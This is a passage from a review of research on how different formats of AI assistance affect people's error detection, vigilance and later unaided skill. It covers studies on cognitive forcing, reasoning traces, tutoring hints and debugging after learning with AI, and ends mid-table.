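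Suppose a rule comes up eight times and ε is 0.15. Before any fading, someone who checks every time builds up a total weight of 8, while someone who checks 16% of the time builds up about 2.3 on average.

The stronger the rule, the more likely a person is to recognize months later that it applies to a new claim, and recognition makes the right response more likely. The model assigns each new claim its rule and does not explain how people choose between several that might apply. This is a serious gap because the hard part of everyday vigilance is often noticing what needs checking.

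### The accuracy paradox

The theory implies that people can learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know is sometimes wrong, even if they read a correct explanation after every claim. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. Doubt helps only by prompting people to check, so this difference should disappear when the task already requires checking.

Trattner simulated the theory with 1,000 sets of parameter values and 300 people per condition. The simulated people practised on 24 claims in three weekly sessions, then judged new claims without the assistant 90 days later. When they could copy verdicts, they checked 16% of those from an assistant described as always right. They checked 40% when an equally accurate assistant came with a stated error rate, and 57% when the assistant actually made errors at that rate. Compared with the always-right assistant, the stated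 error rate alone raised later accuracy by a median of 2.4 percentage points, actual errors raised it by 3.6, and forcing a check with the always-right assistant raised it by 5.8.

With forced checks, the assistant's reliability made no difference, but the theory's definitions guarantee that result. The sizes of the other differences depend heavily on the parameter values.

The boldest prediction is that stating an error rate helps even if people never see an error. Trattner cites earlier research on automated aids in which people who had experienced failures checked more than people who had only heard about them. A general notice that an assistant can make mistakes would probably help even less than a stated rate.

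A larger limitation is that ordinary users get no independent explanation after each answer. The man with the blood-pressure tablets seldom finds out whether a reply was right, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that without this feedback his trust will not rise and fall with the assistant's accuracy. Trattner places both ordinary use and the decline of existing skills outside the theory, so it fits training courses better than everyday chatbot use.

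It also mainly concerns unaided judgment. For later use of an assistant, Trattner predicts that if everyone checks equally often, people with better unaided judgment should reject more of its wrong verdicts without rejecting more of its right ones. This would raise d′ in an aided probe. If practice with a reliable assistant has also made people check less, the two effects will be mixed.

### Evidence that could separate the rival explanations

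The closest alternative to Trattner's theory is that doubt makes a check more thorough as well as more likely. Kubsch takes a similar view, in which vigilance determines how deeply people process a claim, from simple acceptance to close scrutiny. Doubt might also make people attend more closely to feedback, or make a correction more surprising and so easier to remember.

When people can copy the assistant's verdict, all these ideas lead to much the same predictions. To separate them, researchers would have to require everyone to check and tell only some people that the assistant makes mistakes. The warned group should do better later if doubt improves people's checks, but not if it only prompts them to check.

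The expected difference is small, however, so a study that found no difference could easily have missed a real one. In Trattner's simulations, the warned group was only 0.9 points ahead when doubt doubled what people learned from each check and explanation. If the true difference were zero, a study would need about 530 people per condition to rule out a difference of 2 points or more, and about 2,100 to rule out a difference of 1 point or more.

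Giving people less practice would make the test more sensitive. With three practice claims per rule instead of eight, the same doubling produced a difference of 2.2 points. Researchers could also record how long people spend on the part of the evidence the rule concerns. If a warning lengthens that time even when the check is required, doubt probably does more than trigger checks.

Research on worked examples, which are problems shown with complete solutions, raises a more basic objection. Beginners learn well from worked examples, and a direct answer with a good explanation is much like one. If reading an explanation taught as much as making a check, ε would be 1 and all of Trattner's predicted gains would disappear. Even at an ε of 0.6, the predicted gain from forcing a check falls from 5.8 points to 1.

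Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples*, tested three kinds of example on 155 computer science students learning logic proofs. Some students read complete solutions, some filled in missing steps with hints, and some found and fixed unmarked errors. Students who filled in steps or fixed errors did better on the final test than those who only read. Filling in steps helped students with little prior knowledge, while fixing errors helped those with more.

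If the same holds for AI advice, finding the flaw in an argument may be too hard for beginners at first, and the best format for help may change as they learn. The final test required students to construct proofs, so it did not measure whether practice at finding errors made them better at finding new ones.

Asher and colleagues' participants were beginners too, since the researchers admitted only people who had failed a similar problem. Explanations did not reliably help them more than the correct answer alone. This is only weak evidence against explanations as a substitute for practice, because all participants had tried each problem before reading anything. The experiment compared explanation with further practice and did not test what people learn from reading an explanation without ever attempting the problem.

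Two other possible explanations need separate tests. People may learn from effort of any kind, in which case an equally long task that requires no checking should also help. Or people who have met errors may simply become more suspicious. In Trattner's simulations, a moderate shift towards caution lowered accuracy by about 10 points on claims that deserved acceptance and raised it by about 4 points on the others. These effects were almost the same for rules that people had practised and one they had not, whereas real learning should help only with the practised rules.

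The table shows how each change should affect later unaided judgment if the explanation in the first column is right.

| Explanation | Force a check | State an error rate, verdict copyable | State an error rate, check forced | Let people meet errors, verdict copyable | Lengthen the task without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt only triggers checks (Trattner's theory) | Better | Better | No change | Better | No change |
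| Doubt also improves checks or attention to feedback | Better | Better | Slightly better | Better | No change |
| Explanations teach as much as checks | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Only corrected errors teach | No change | No change | No change | Better | No change |
| Any effort teaches | Better | Better | Slightly better | Better | Better |

### The case for handing work over

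Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) argue that whether offloading is harmful depends on what people hand over. A student who asks how to approach a fraction problem still does the arithmetic, while one who asks for the solution misses the practice the exercise is meant to provide. For an accountant who needs the same sum for a tax return, getting the solution may be appropriate.

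Ru distinguishes delegating work from delegating judgment. People can let an AI search, calculate and draft while they decide what counts as evidence and when to stop. They can also do many of the steps themselves while accepting the AI's view of what the problem is. A series of questions from an AI can lead people to accept its view in this way, because choosing the questions means deciding what matters. For example, someone who is asked how long a fasting trial lasted may never wonder who took part in it.

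Someone who stops checking an AI's work may be making the right decision rather than being complacent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check an AI's draft. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it means losing 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, the best checking time is 5 × ln(error rate/0.85%) minutes, or about 12 minutes when 9% of drafts are wrong. Below it, the best checking time is zero.

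It is hard to know which side of the threshold an assistant is on. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%, a worker would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Underestimating the rate also wastes more time than overestimating it. If 9% of drafts are wrong, a worker who believes the rate is ten times lower loses 33.5 minutes per draft, including later losses, while one who believes it is ten times higher loses only 7. Lijo, an independent researcher, tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers but has no new data on people.

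Occasional checks may be worthwhile even below the threshold, because they are how people learn that an assistant has changed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, similarly argues that as agents improve, checking serves less to catch frequent errors and more to keep users' trust in line with the agents' reliability.

Worse performance without an assistant is also weak evidence of harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a separate proposal for testing, defines "Tool-Removal Cost" as the difference between people's performance with an assistant and without it after practice. Despite its name, this measures how useful the assistant is at that moment, not how much skill people have lost.

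Trattner gives a made-up example in which people who practised with AI judge 70% of new claims correctly some time later. People who practised without AI also score 70%, and people who did not practise score 60%. In an earlier test, access to the assistant had raised the AI group's accuracy by 20 points. That gain shows that the assistant was useful, yet practising with it helped people's later accuracy as much as practising without it.

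Assistance that asks questions also has drawbacks. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 mechanical engineers who used generative AI to design an engine bracket. Some had a voice assistant that a person operated behind the scenes. Engineers with an assistant produced more workable designs than those without one, but questions alone helped less when engineers had already settled on a wrong assumption. Sometimes the support increased overreliance. A plain correction may work better than another question for someone who is confidently mistaken.

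More activity does not always mean more learning. Trattner argues that learning depends on whether people rehearse something they will need later. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them depend more on the system. They also cite evidence that people bypass such restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available. If some members of the question group in a month-long study do this at home, they will be getting direct answers too.

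## Experiments with the assistant present

People have little opportunity to switch to another chatbot during a fifteen-minute experiment, so such experiments isolate fairly well how a format affects error detection while people are using it. Much of this research follows *To Trust or to Think*, which brought "cognitive forcing" from medicine to AI advice. Cognitive forcing interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they think before they accept a suggestion.

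The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing an ingredient with little carbohydrate. It also listed the ingredients it had recognized, so an attentive person could catch the mistake by noticing that, say, the potatoes in the picture were missing from its list.

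Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs showed the same suggestion and explanation, but one did so after people had made their own judgment, one when they asked, and one after a 30-second wait. For comparison, some people answered the questions without AI.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing design |
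|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People rejected 52% of wrong suggestions with forcing, compared with 36% without it. Rejecting a suggestion did not always lead to the right answer, since people in both groups made their own mistakes in about a quarter of the choices. People who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who saw none, and forcing recovered less than half of that loss.

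Overall accuracy was practically the same in the two groups, which implies that forcing made people less accurate when the suggestion was right. A quarter of the scored questions came with a wrong suggestion. On the rest, accuracy can be roughly estimated from the averages at 72% with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. This suggests that forcing led people to reject some good advice along with the bad. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from people rejecting suggestions more readily, rather than getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

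The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another. A 30-second wait alone may work about as well as requiring people to make a judgment first, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

### Showing the reasoning first

If forcing works because people form their own view before they see the AI's, an assistant that shows its reasoning but holds back its answer might also help. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explaining Too Much?* with 559 people, who each solved ten problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group's assistant gave only an answer, and another's added a short summary of its reasoning. The third group first saw a full reasoning trace, the long working text that some models write before they answer, and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers hoped they would reach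 a tentative answer of their own first.

That group did worst, solving an average of 5.46 problems, compared with 6.18 for people who saw only answers and 6.11 for people who saw summaries.

The full traces came from a different model, because the other two groups used GPT-5, whose complete reasoning is not available. Both models solved five of the ten problems, so the groups received equally accurate answers, but the full traces may have been harder to follow or more misleading than GPT-5's summaries. The scores also combine problems the AI got right with problems it got wrong. If everyone had answered correctly whenever the AI did, the answer-only group would have solved 24% of the problems the AI got wrong and the full-trace group 9%. These are the lowest possible figures, and some of the gap between the groups may come from people who read a long trace and then rejected a correct answer.

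Participants' accounts, which hardly mentioned the button, suggest why it did not work as intended. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the AI as their main source of answers, and only 21% described working out an answer and comparing it with the AI's. In the summary group, the figures were 28% and 29%. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and some asked the assistant to shorten it, which turned their format into the summary one. A trace gives people a finished argument to follow during the 30 seconds when a blank wait would leave them alone with the problem.

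All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, even though the researchers had promised a small bonus for an exact estimate. People who saw full traces overestimated the most because they had solved fewer problems.

The length of an AI response may matter even when the response states its conclusion explicitly. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals whether each of 15 AI responses to critical-thinking questions was correct. Every response contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven, the researchers had changed only the conclusion, so it contradicted the analysis.

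| Response length | Wrong responses rejected | Right responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 25% | 29% |
| Middle third | 54% | 19% |
| Longest third | 31% | 21% |

When responses were short, participants rejected right ones about as often as wrong ones, so they were not telling them apart. They seemed to do much better with medium-length responses, but the seven wrong responses were spread over three lengths, with only two or three at each. One unusually obvious contradiction could explain the improvement. The researchers also did not write long and short versions of the same response, so the effect of length cannot be separated from the difficulty of the question.

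A firmer result is that people missed many errors at every length, even though looking for errors was their whole task and the evidence against each wrong conclusion was in the lines just above it. Some did notice, and one wrote of "a switch at the end", but participants often trusted the reasoning and then deferred to the conclusion. They did worse than older work on automation would suggest, since people in those experiments monitored well when they had nothing else to do.

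### Questions about a plan

An assistant can also show its work in full and then question people about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI plans, the lists of steps that some assistants produce before carrying out a request. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed a plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three plans had a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One included a wrong step, one left out a necessary step, and one added irrelevant steps.

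After reading the draft, everyone rated how ready it was to use. One group then had to work out what the AI had assumed in choosing a particular step. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the draft again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

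People who had looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who had considered what might change accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was larger than chance would explain, but neither they nor the group that answered both questions differed reliably from the control group. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer the question about assumptions to the one about what might change, but no good evidence that either is better than no question.

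Uneven dropout weakens even the result in favour of looking for assumptions. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, yet 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group, so at least a quarter of the assumptions group must have dropped out. If the least patient people left, those who remained would have caught more errors even if the question had no effect.

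The analysis is also inconsistent. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The same model shows people doing better on tasks with errors, whereas the simple averages show them doing worse. Coding the outcome backwards, so that a higher score meant less accurate feedback, would explain both reversals. Without a recheck of the data, it is unclear from this experiment whether looking for assumptions helped.

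The control condition may also have hidden a real benefit. Everyone rated the draft before the questions appeared, so people in the control group had already stopped to judge it, which users of an ordinary writing assistant don't have to do.

### Several answers, or parts of one

People might doubt a suggestion more readily if they see an alternative next to it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on 191 questions chosen because the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident about them. People working alone answered 28.4% correctly. Those who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, answered 38.3% correctly, about the same as the model alone.

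Most of this improvement came from people agreeing with the model when it was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Seeing a second answer gave people little help in catching the model's errors, but it did not make them worse at it.

The same researchers also tried delegating subtasks. The model divided a question into parts, answered them, and gave people the parts where its confidence was low to answer as well. It then combined all the parts into a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long reading passages and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It did not rise on questions about whether someone was being deceptive, probably because the parts concerned the topic of a conversation, so nobody had to consider whether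 the speaker was behaving suspiciously. But only about 30 of the 191 questions concerned deception. Because the model wrote every final answer, none of these scores directly measures whether people noticed errors.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested similar formats on a much larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about general facts, reasoning, bias, and deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, each with a short rationale and none marked as the model's preferred answer. Others worked through subtasks with Google's Gemini, which filled in the parts where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

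The table compares people's answers with and without help, grouped by whether the same model had answered the question correctly in a separate run. Each figure comes from a vote among three people.

| | Correct when the model was wrong | Correct when the model was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% |
| With three candidate answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% |
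| Alone, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | about 78% | 62.5% |
| With subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | about 89% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help were much less likely to be right on questions the model got wrong. These losses occurred even though both formats left part of the judgment to the person rather than giving a direct answer.

When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked one of the listed candidates seldom chose the right one. Only 11% did so on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about which of two replies a user would prefer. Choosing at random would have produced better results. Perhaps the model wrote a more convincing rationale for its preferred answer, or perhaps the same features of a question misled both the model and the people.

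The subtasks failed for the simpler reason that they left people little to fill in. On the largest set of questions, about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. People who were meant to share the thinking were usually given a finished answer to approve. Any format that requests human input only where a model's confidence is low has this weakness, because when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the person has nothing to fill in.

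The size of the losses is uncertain. Shi and colleagues recruited participants separately for each format, and their records do not show random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Voting can also exaggerate a change in individual accuracy. If every question had two options and everyone had the same independent chance of being right, a fall in the vote's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% would correspond to a fall in each person's accuracy from about 41% to 29%.

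On questions about general and cultural facts, the models could search the web in the separate run used to classify the questions but not while assisting people, so the advice people saw may have differed from the answer in that run. On one set of fact questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points, probably in part because the advice was worse than what people could find for themselves.

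Judging whether an AI agent's detailed plans were safe was the task that came closest to measuring a true catch rate. People working alone recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for people with candidate answers and 84.9% for people with subtasks. Those with help were also less likely to call a safe plan unsafe. They seem to have needed stronger evidence before raising an alarm, although only 11 people did this task alone.

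Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. On one question set, older data had been included by mistake, so the unassisted group had about seven answers per question and the assisted groups had about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the extra answers made assistance look harmful, and the researchers removed them. On another set, their software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected form. Correcting this removed most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that set.

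Shi and colleagues think it is more promising to show people the evidence without a verdict. They cite *Human-AI Complementarity*, the fact-checking study described earlier, in which people relied on an assistant more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its overall judgment. They also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice, but they tested neither approach in their own experiment.

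### Who benefits and who objects

The forcing experiment with meals is also a source for the common claims that these designs mainly help people who enjoy thinking and that users dislike them. Its data only partly support each claim.

The researchers used four questionnaire items to measure "need for cognition", the enjoyment of mental effort, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredient choices by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. A gap appeared only when people also had to choose the best replacement. High scorers then improved from 2% to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers analysed each group separately and did not test whether the two gains differed, so the results suggest but do not establish that high scorers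 benefited more.

When the AI's explanations appeared immediately, people who enjoyed thinking chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others, so they were not more resistant to bad advice to begin with. But the others were hardly better at catching errors, because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also gave them slightly lower scores for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but chance could explain both differences. They least wanted to use the design with no AI at all, which they also found the most difficult. The clearest objections to forcing came from people who enjoyed thinking, who may also be the people it helps most. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 with forcing, while trust among the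 others was 3.93 either way.

Later experiments show little sign that people generally dislike demanding formats. Fernandes and colleagues found that people enjoyed both kinds of visible reasoning more than a bare answer and reported about the same workload, though the full traces led to lower scores. In the writing experiment, people rated two questions in a row as more helpful than either question alone, but the pair did not reliably reduce the number of errors they missed. A designer who relied on user ratings would therefore sometimes reject formats that help people catch more errors in favor of formats that help less.

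### When one format follows another

Each experiment scored people on a format while they were using it. The meal experiment could in principle also have tested later effects, because every participant used two designs in succession, answering 13 questions with each. Some must have moved from immediate explanations to no AI, and others from forcing to no AI. Comparing their unaided answers would be a small test of how each format affects later work without AI.

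The published analysis combines the two halves of the session. The researchers could hardly have separated them, because they drew each person's two designs at random from nine, including three exploratory designs that they did not report. With that method, about six people would have gone from explanations to no AI, and about nine from forcing to no AI.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, a person could rate one set of questions with an assistant and another alone. If assistance has an after-effect, the scores for people working alone may already include some of it. The meal experiment cannot show whether forcing taught people to look at the plate or only made them look while it was in place.

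## Experiments that take the assistant away

To find out whether a format has a lasting effect on people, researchers have to remove the assistant and give everyone the same test. Such an experiment is stronger evidence about vigilance if people were randomly assigned to formats and if the later test asked them to find errors rather than just solve more problems. So far, the experiments that randomised answers against hints or questions have tested problem solving, while those that came closest to testing error detection mostly compared AI with no AI.

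### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared answers with hints in ordinary mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part. Some classes practised with their textbook and notes, some with a chatbot called GPT Base, and some with a tutor called GPT Tutor. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked identical, but their hidden instructions differed. GPT Base's instructions were to follow the pupil's requests, so it usually gave a full solution when a pupil asked for the answer. GPT Tutor's instructions were to find out what the pupil had tried, give small hints and never reveal the whole solution.

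Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. A teacher went over a topic, pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both practice and exam counted towards pupils' grades.

The table shows average scores, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades and some other differences.

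| | Textbook only | Chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam | 32% | 27% | 32% |

During practice, pupils using the chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and pupils using the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the tutor group scored about the same.

The exam measured mathematical skill and contained no errors to find. The practice stage is more informative about vigilance, because the chatbot was often wrong. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It made reasoning errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%.

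Pupils of this age know arithmetic fairly well, so those who read the solutions should have caught arithmetic errors more easily than faulty reasoning. But practice scores fell about as steeply on problems where the chatbot tended to make arithmetic errors as on problems where it tended to reason badly. The estimates imply that if its reasoning always failed on a problem, its users would score about 9 points out of 100 below pupils who had only a textbook. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were simply copying.

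Nobody knows whether pupils with the tutor would have caught more errors, because the tutor made so few. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for both assistants. GPT Tutor's instructions contained the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. So pupils with the tutor got accurate help as well as hints, while pupils with the chatbot got answers that were wrong half the time. Pupils also spent 13% longer with the tutor than others did with the chatbot.

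One analysis partly separates format from accuracy. It estimates scores on exam problems for which the chatbot always solved the matching practice problem correctly. On these, pupils who had used the chatbot would score 3.5 points below the textbook group, and pupils who had used the tutor would score 2.9 points above it. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they suggest a gap between tutor and chatbot at least as large as the one in the main results. Accuracy alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the tutor's advantage.

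Pupils were largely unaware of these effects. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and those with the tutor significantly overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Pupils who don't know they lack a skill have no reason to check answers more carefully.

### Forty-four classrooms

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., October 2026) reanalysed the Turkish data as part of a general framework for describing how past AI use changes people. It reproduced the original estimates but found the exam results much less certain.

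Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to a format. The main analysis has 2,848 exam results, but they come from only 44 classes. Of these, 17 had the textbook, 13 the chatbot and 14 the tutor. Pupils in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores tend to be correlated, and adding more pupils from the same classes would add little information. The original paper used a standard correction for this, which works well with many classes but can understate the uncertainty when there are few and they are unevenly spread.

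Teachers were unevenly spread across the groups. Because the analysis allows for differences between teachers, it relies heavily on those who had classes in more than one group. Six of the 13 chatbot classes had teachers with no class in any other group, so those classes could not help separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied two methods designed for such cases. One widens the margin of error to account for the small number of classes in each comparison. The other simulates thousands of experiments in which the format makes no difference and counts how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appears. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the formats had the same effect.

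| Exam comparison | Difference (points out of 100) | p, usual correction | p, small-sample methods | 95% interval, small-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against textbook | −5.4 | 0.02 | 0.11 and 0.10 | −12.4 to 1.5 |
| Tutor against textbook | −0.4 | 0.75 | 0.81 and 0.78 | −4.2 to 3.3 |
| Tutor against chatbot | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.14 and 0.13 | −2.0 to 12.0 |

Only the comparison between the tutor and the chatbot bears on the difference between hints and answers. The best estimate is that pupils who had practised with hints scored 5 points higher than those who had used the chatbot. But the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a 12-point lead, which would be more than a third of the average exam score. The estimate also depends on the analysis. Without the adjustment for teachers, the tutor's lead over the chatbot shrinks from 5.0 points to 2.6, and the chatbot's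 loss against the textbook shrinks from 5.4 points to 2.0.

The reanalysis weakens the evidence for the 17% loss, and people who cite that loss as an established fact are claiming more than the experiment can support. But none of this shows that the chatbot was harmless, because an experiment with 44 classes could easily miss a real loss of 5 points.

A different result holds under every method of analysis. The tutor raised practice scores by 36 points, but the gain disappeared minutes later when pupils worked alone on closely matched exam problems. The small-sample interval rules out an exam benefit of more than 3.3 points. Practice scores with the tutor were therefore a very poor guide to what pupils could do alone, even though the tutor withheld its answers.

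### When people choose their own kind of help

Liu and colleagues randomised 1,222 individuals across three experiments, so they avoided the problem of too few classes. In each experiment, people who had used the AI solved fewer of the final problems than the control group once it was removed: 57% against 74% in the first fraction experiment, 71% against 77% in the second, and 76% against 89% in reading comprehension. The AI users also skipped more problems, as described earlier.

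These experiments randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Answers and hints can be compared only within the AI group of the second fraction experiment, where people chose how to use the assistant. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications.

People who choose to ask for hints may simply be better at fractions, or more willing to try. The strongest reason to suspect this is that 37 people who had the assistant but reported never using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, which had no assistant. Not using an assistant is unlikely to improve anyone's arithmetic, so these people were probably more skilled or more determined from the start.

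Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand. This offers limited reassurance, because the non-users had also scored about the same as the control group on those problems. The pretest evidently did not detect whatever set the non-users apart.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of selection from the effect of using the AI. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the control group should contain the same mix of people who would have asked for answers, asked for hints or ignored the assistant. Suppose the non-users would have scored 89% in either group. For the overall average to match the control group's 77%, everyone else in the AI group would have had to average about 75% without the AI. They actually averaged 68%, so under this assumption using the AI lowered their scores by about 7 points.

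The data do not show how that loss was divided, and the published averages fit at least two accounts. If hints did no harm, people who asked for answers would have scored 75% without the AI and lost 10 points by using it. If hints and answers did equal harm, people who asked for answers would have scored 72% without the AI and people who asked for hints would have scored 83%, so the entire gap between the groups would have existed before anyone used the assistant.

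The researchers had also supplied the assistant with the solution to every problem, so trusting it was a perfectly good policy.

### Questions after a mistake

In the fencing experiment described earlier, Asher and colleagues randomly assigned individuals to formats. One of the two explanation groups also read about their own mistakes. The dialogue of guiding questions led people to a correct equation after 64% of their mistakes.

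The dialogue group scored 9 points higher out of 100 than the explanation groups on harder versions of the three problems they had practised. The researchers had predicted no benefit, which makes it less likely that they went looking for one. But the result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), so a replication would be useful.

The dialogue gave no detectable advantage on two other questions. One was about a fence with a missing side, which people had seen in the screening test but not practised. The other, a challenge question, combined several features in a single fence. Such narrow gains give little reason to think that answering an assistant's questions builds a general habit of scrutiny. Vigilance is most useful against unfamiliar kinds of error, and here the benefit did not extend from one sort of fence to another.

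The experiment probably understates the difference between the formats in everyday use, though, because everyone had to attempt the problem before getting help. It therefore compared explanations with questions, both given after a first attempt. Many people ask a chatbot before they have tried anything, so a direct answer replaces their first attempt as well as the correction.

Another possible cause is time, since the dialogue group spent about six minutes longer on the problems. People in the dialogue group who had corrected more of their mistakes did better in the test, but people who find it easier to correct mistakes may do better anyway.

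The dialogue group rated how well the session had prepared them 0.52 standard deviations higher than the explanation groups did, a gap more than twice as large as the dialogue group's advantage on the practised problems. Like the pupils in Turkey, these adults could not judge very accurately what the assistant had taught them.

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, described earlier, people likewise learned when they had to reach the answer themselves, but not from the format in which they made a judgement first. The formats were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison between them is weaker than a randomised one.

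If these results hold, judge-first may be a weak way to preserve skill. The person makes one attempt, then receives a verdict and can stop thinking. In Asher and colleagues' dialogue, or with an explanation that contains no recommendation, the person keeps working until they have an answer. This difference could matter for the man with the blood-pressure tablets, whose assistant might ask what he believes and then tell him the truth, or help him work it out.

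### Finding bugs after learning with AI

Debugging is closer to vigilance than solving fractions is. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well software developers understood an unfamiliar programming library after learning it with or without an AI assistant. The library, Trio, helps Python programs handle several tasks at once. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 engineers, most of them junior, and gave half of them the assistant.

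A quiz a few minutes later focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, the skills the researchers considered most important for supervising code written by AI. Anthropic, the AI company where both researchers work, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the group who coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group had finished the coding tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

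Each group had about 26 people, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The published effect size implies the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 30 points. It is also unclear why debugging suffered most, but less practice is an obvious candidate. People who write code by hand make mistakes, see their programs fail and have to find out why. An assistant that supplies working code removes many of those failures.

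A debugging question is still easier than everyday vigilance in one respect, because people answering it know there may be a fault, while an engineer reading an assistant's code at work gets no such warning. The published averages also don't include a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the people who coded by hand were better at telling good code from bad or just more likely to suspect a fault.

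The experiment did not compare formats either. People in the AI group could ask for finished code or for an explanation, so comparing those who asked for code with those who asked for explanations would raise the same doubts about selection as in the fraction experiment.

The engineers had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. The Next Web distinguishes "deskilling", in which experts decline because they stop practising, from "never-skilling", in which beginners do not become good. The result is relevant to Bainbridge's concern about the operators who would come after the experienced ones. It is not direct evidence about experienced programmers who start using AI.

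### Inheriting an assistant's error

People can also learn a subtly flawed skill from an assistant. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants learned to classify simulated tissue samples as positive or negative by their proportions of dark and light cells. One group then classified 60 samples on their own. The other group saw the same samples, each with a label above it that directly gave the AI's answer. The simulated AI was right about 50 of the samples and always wrong about the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

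A later experiment by Vicente and colleagues used a similar design with 86 medical students. After the assisted phase, the AI disappeared and everyone classified samples alone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give the results:

| Unaided classification | Earlier help from the AI | No earlier help |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on samples the AI had got wrong (40% dark) | 26% | 1% |
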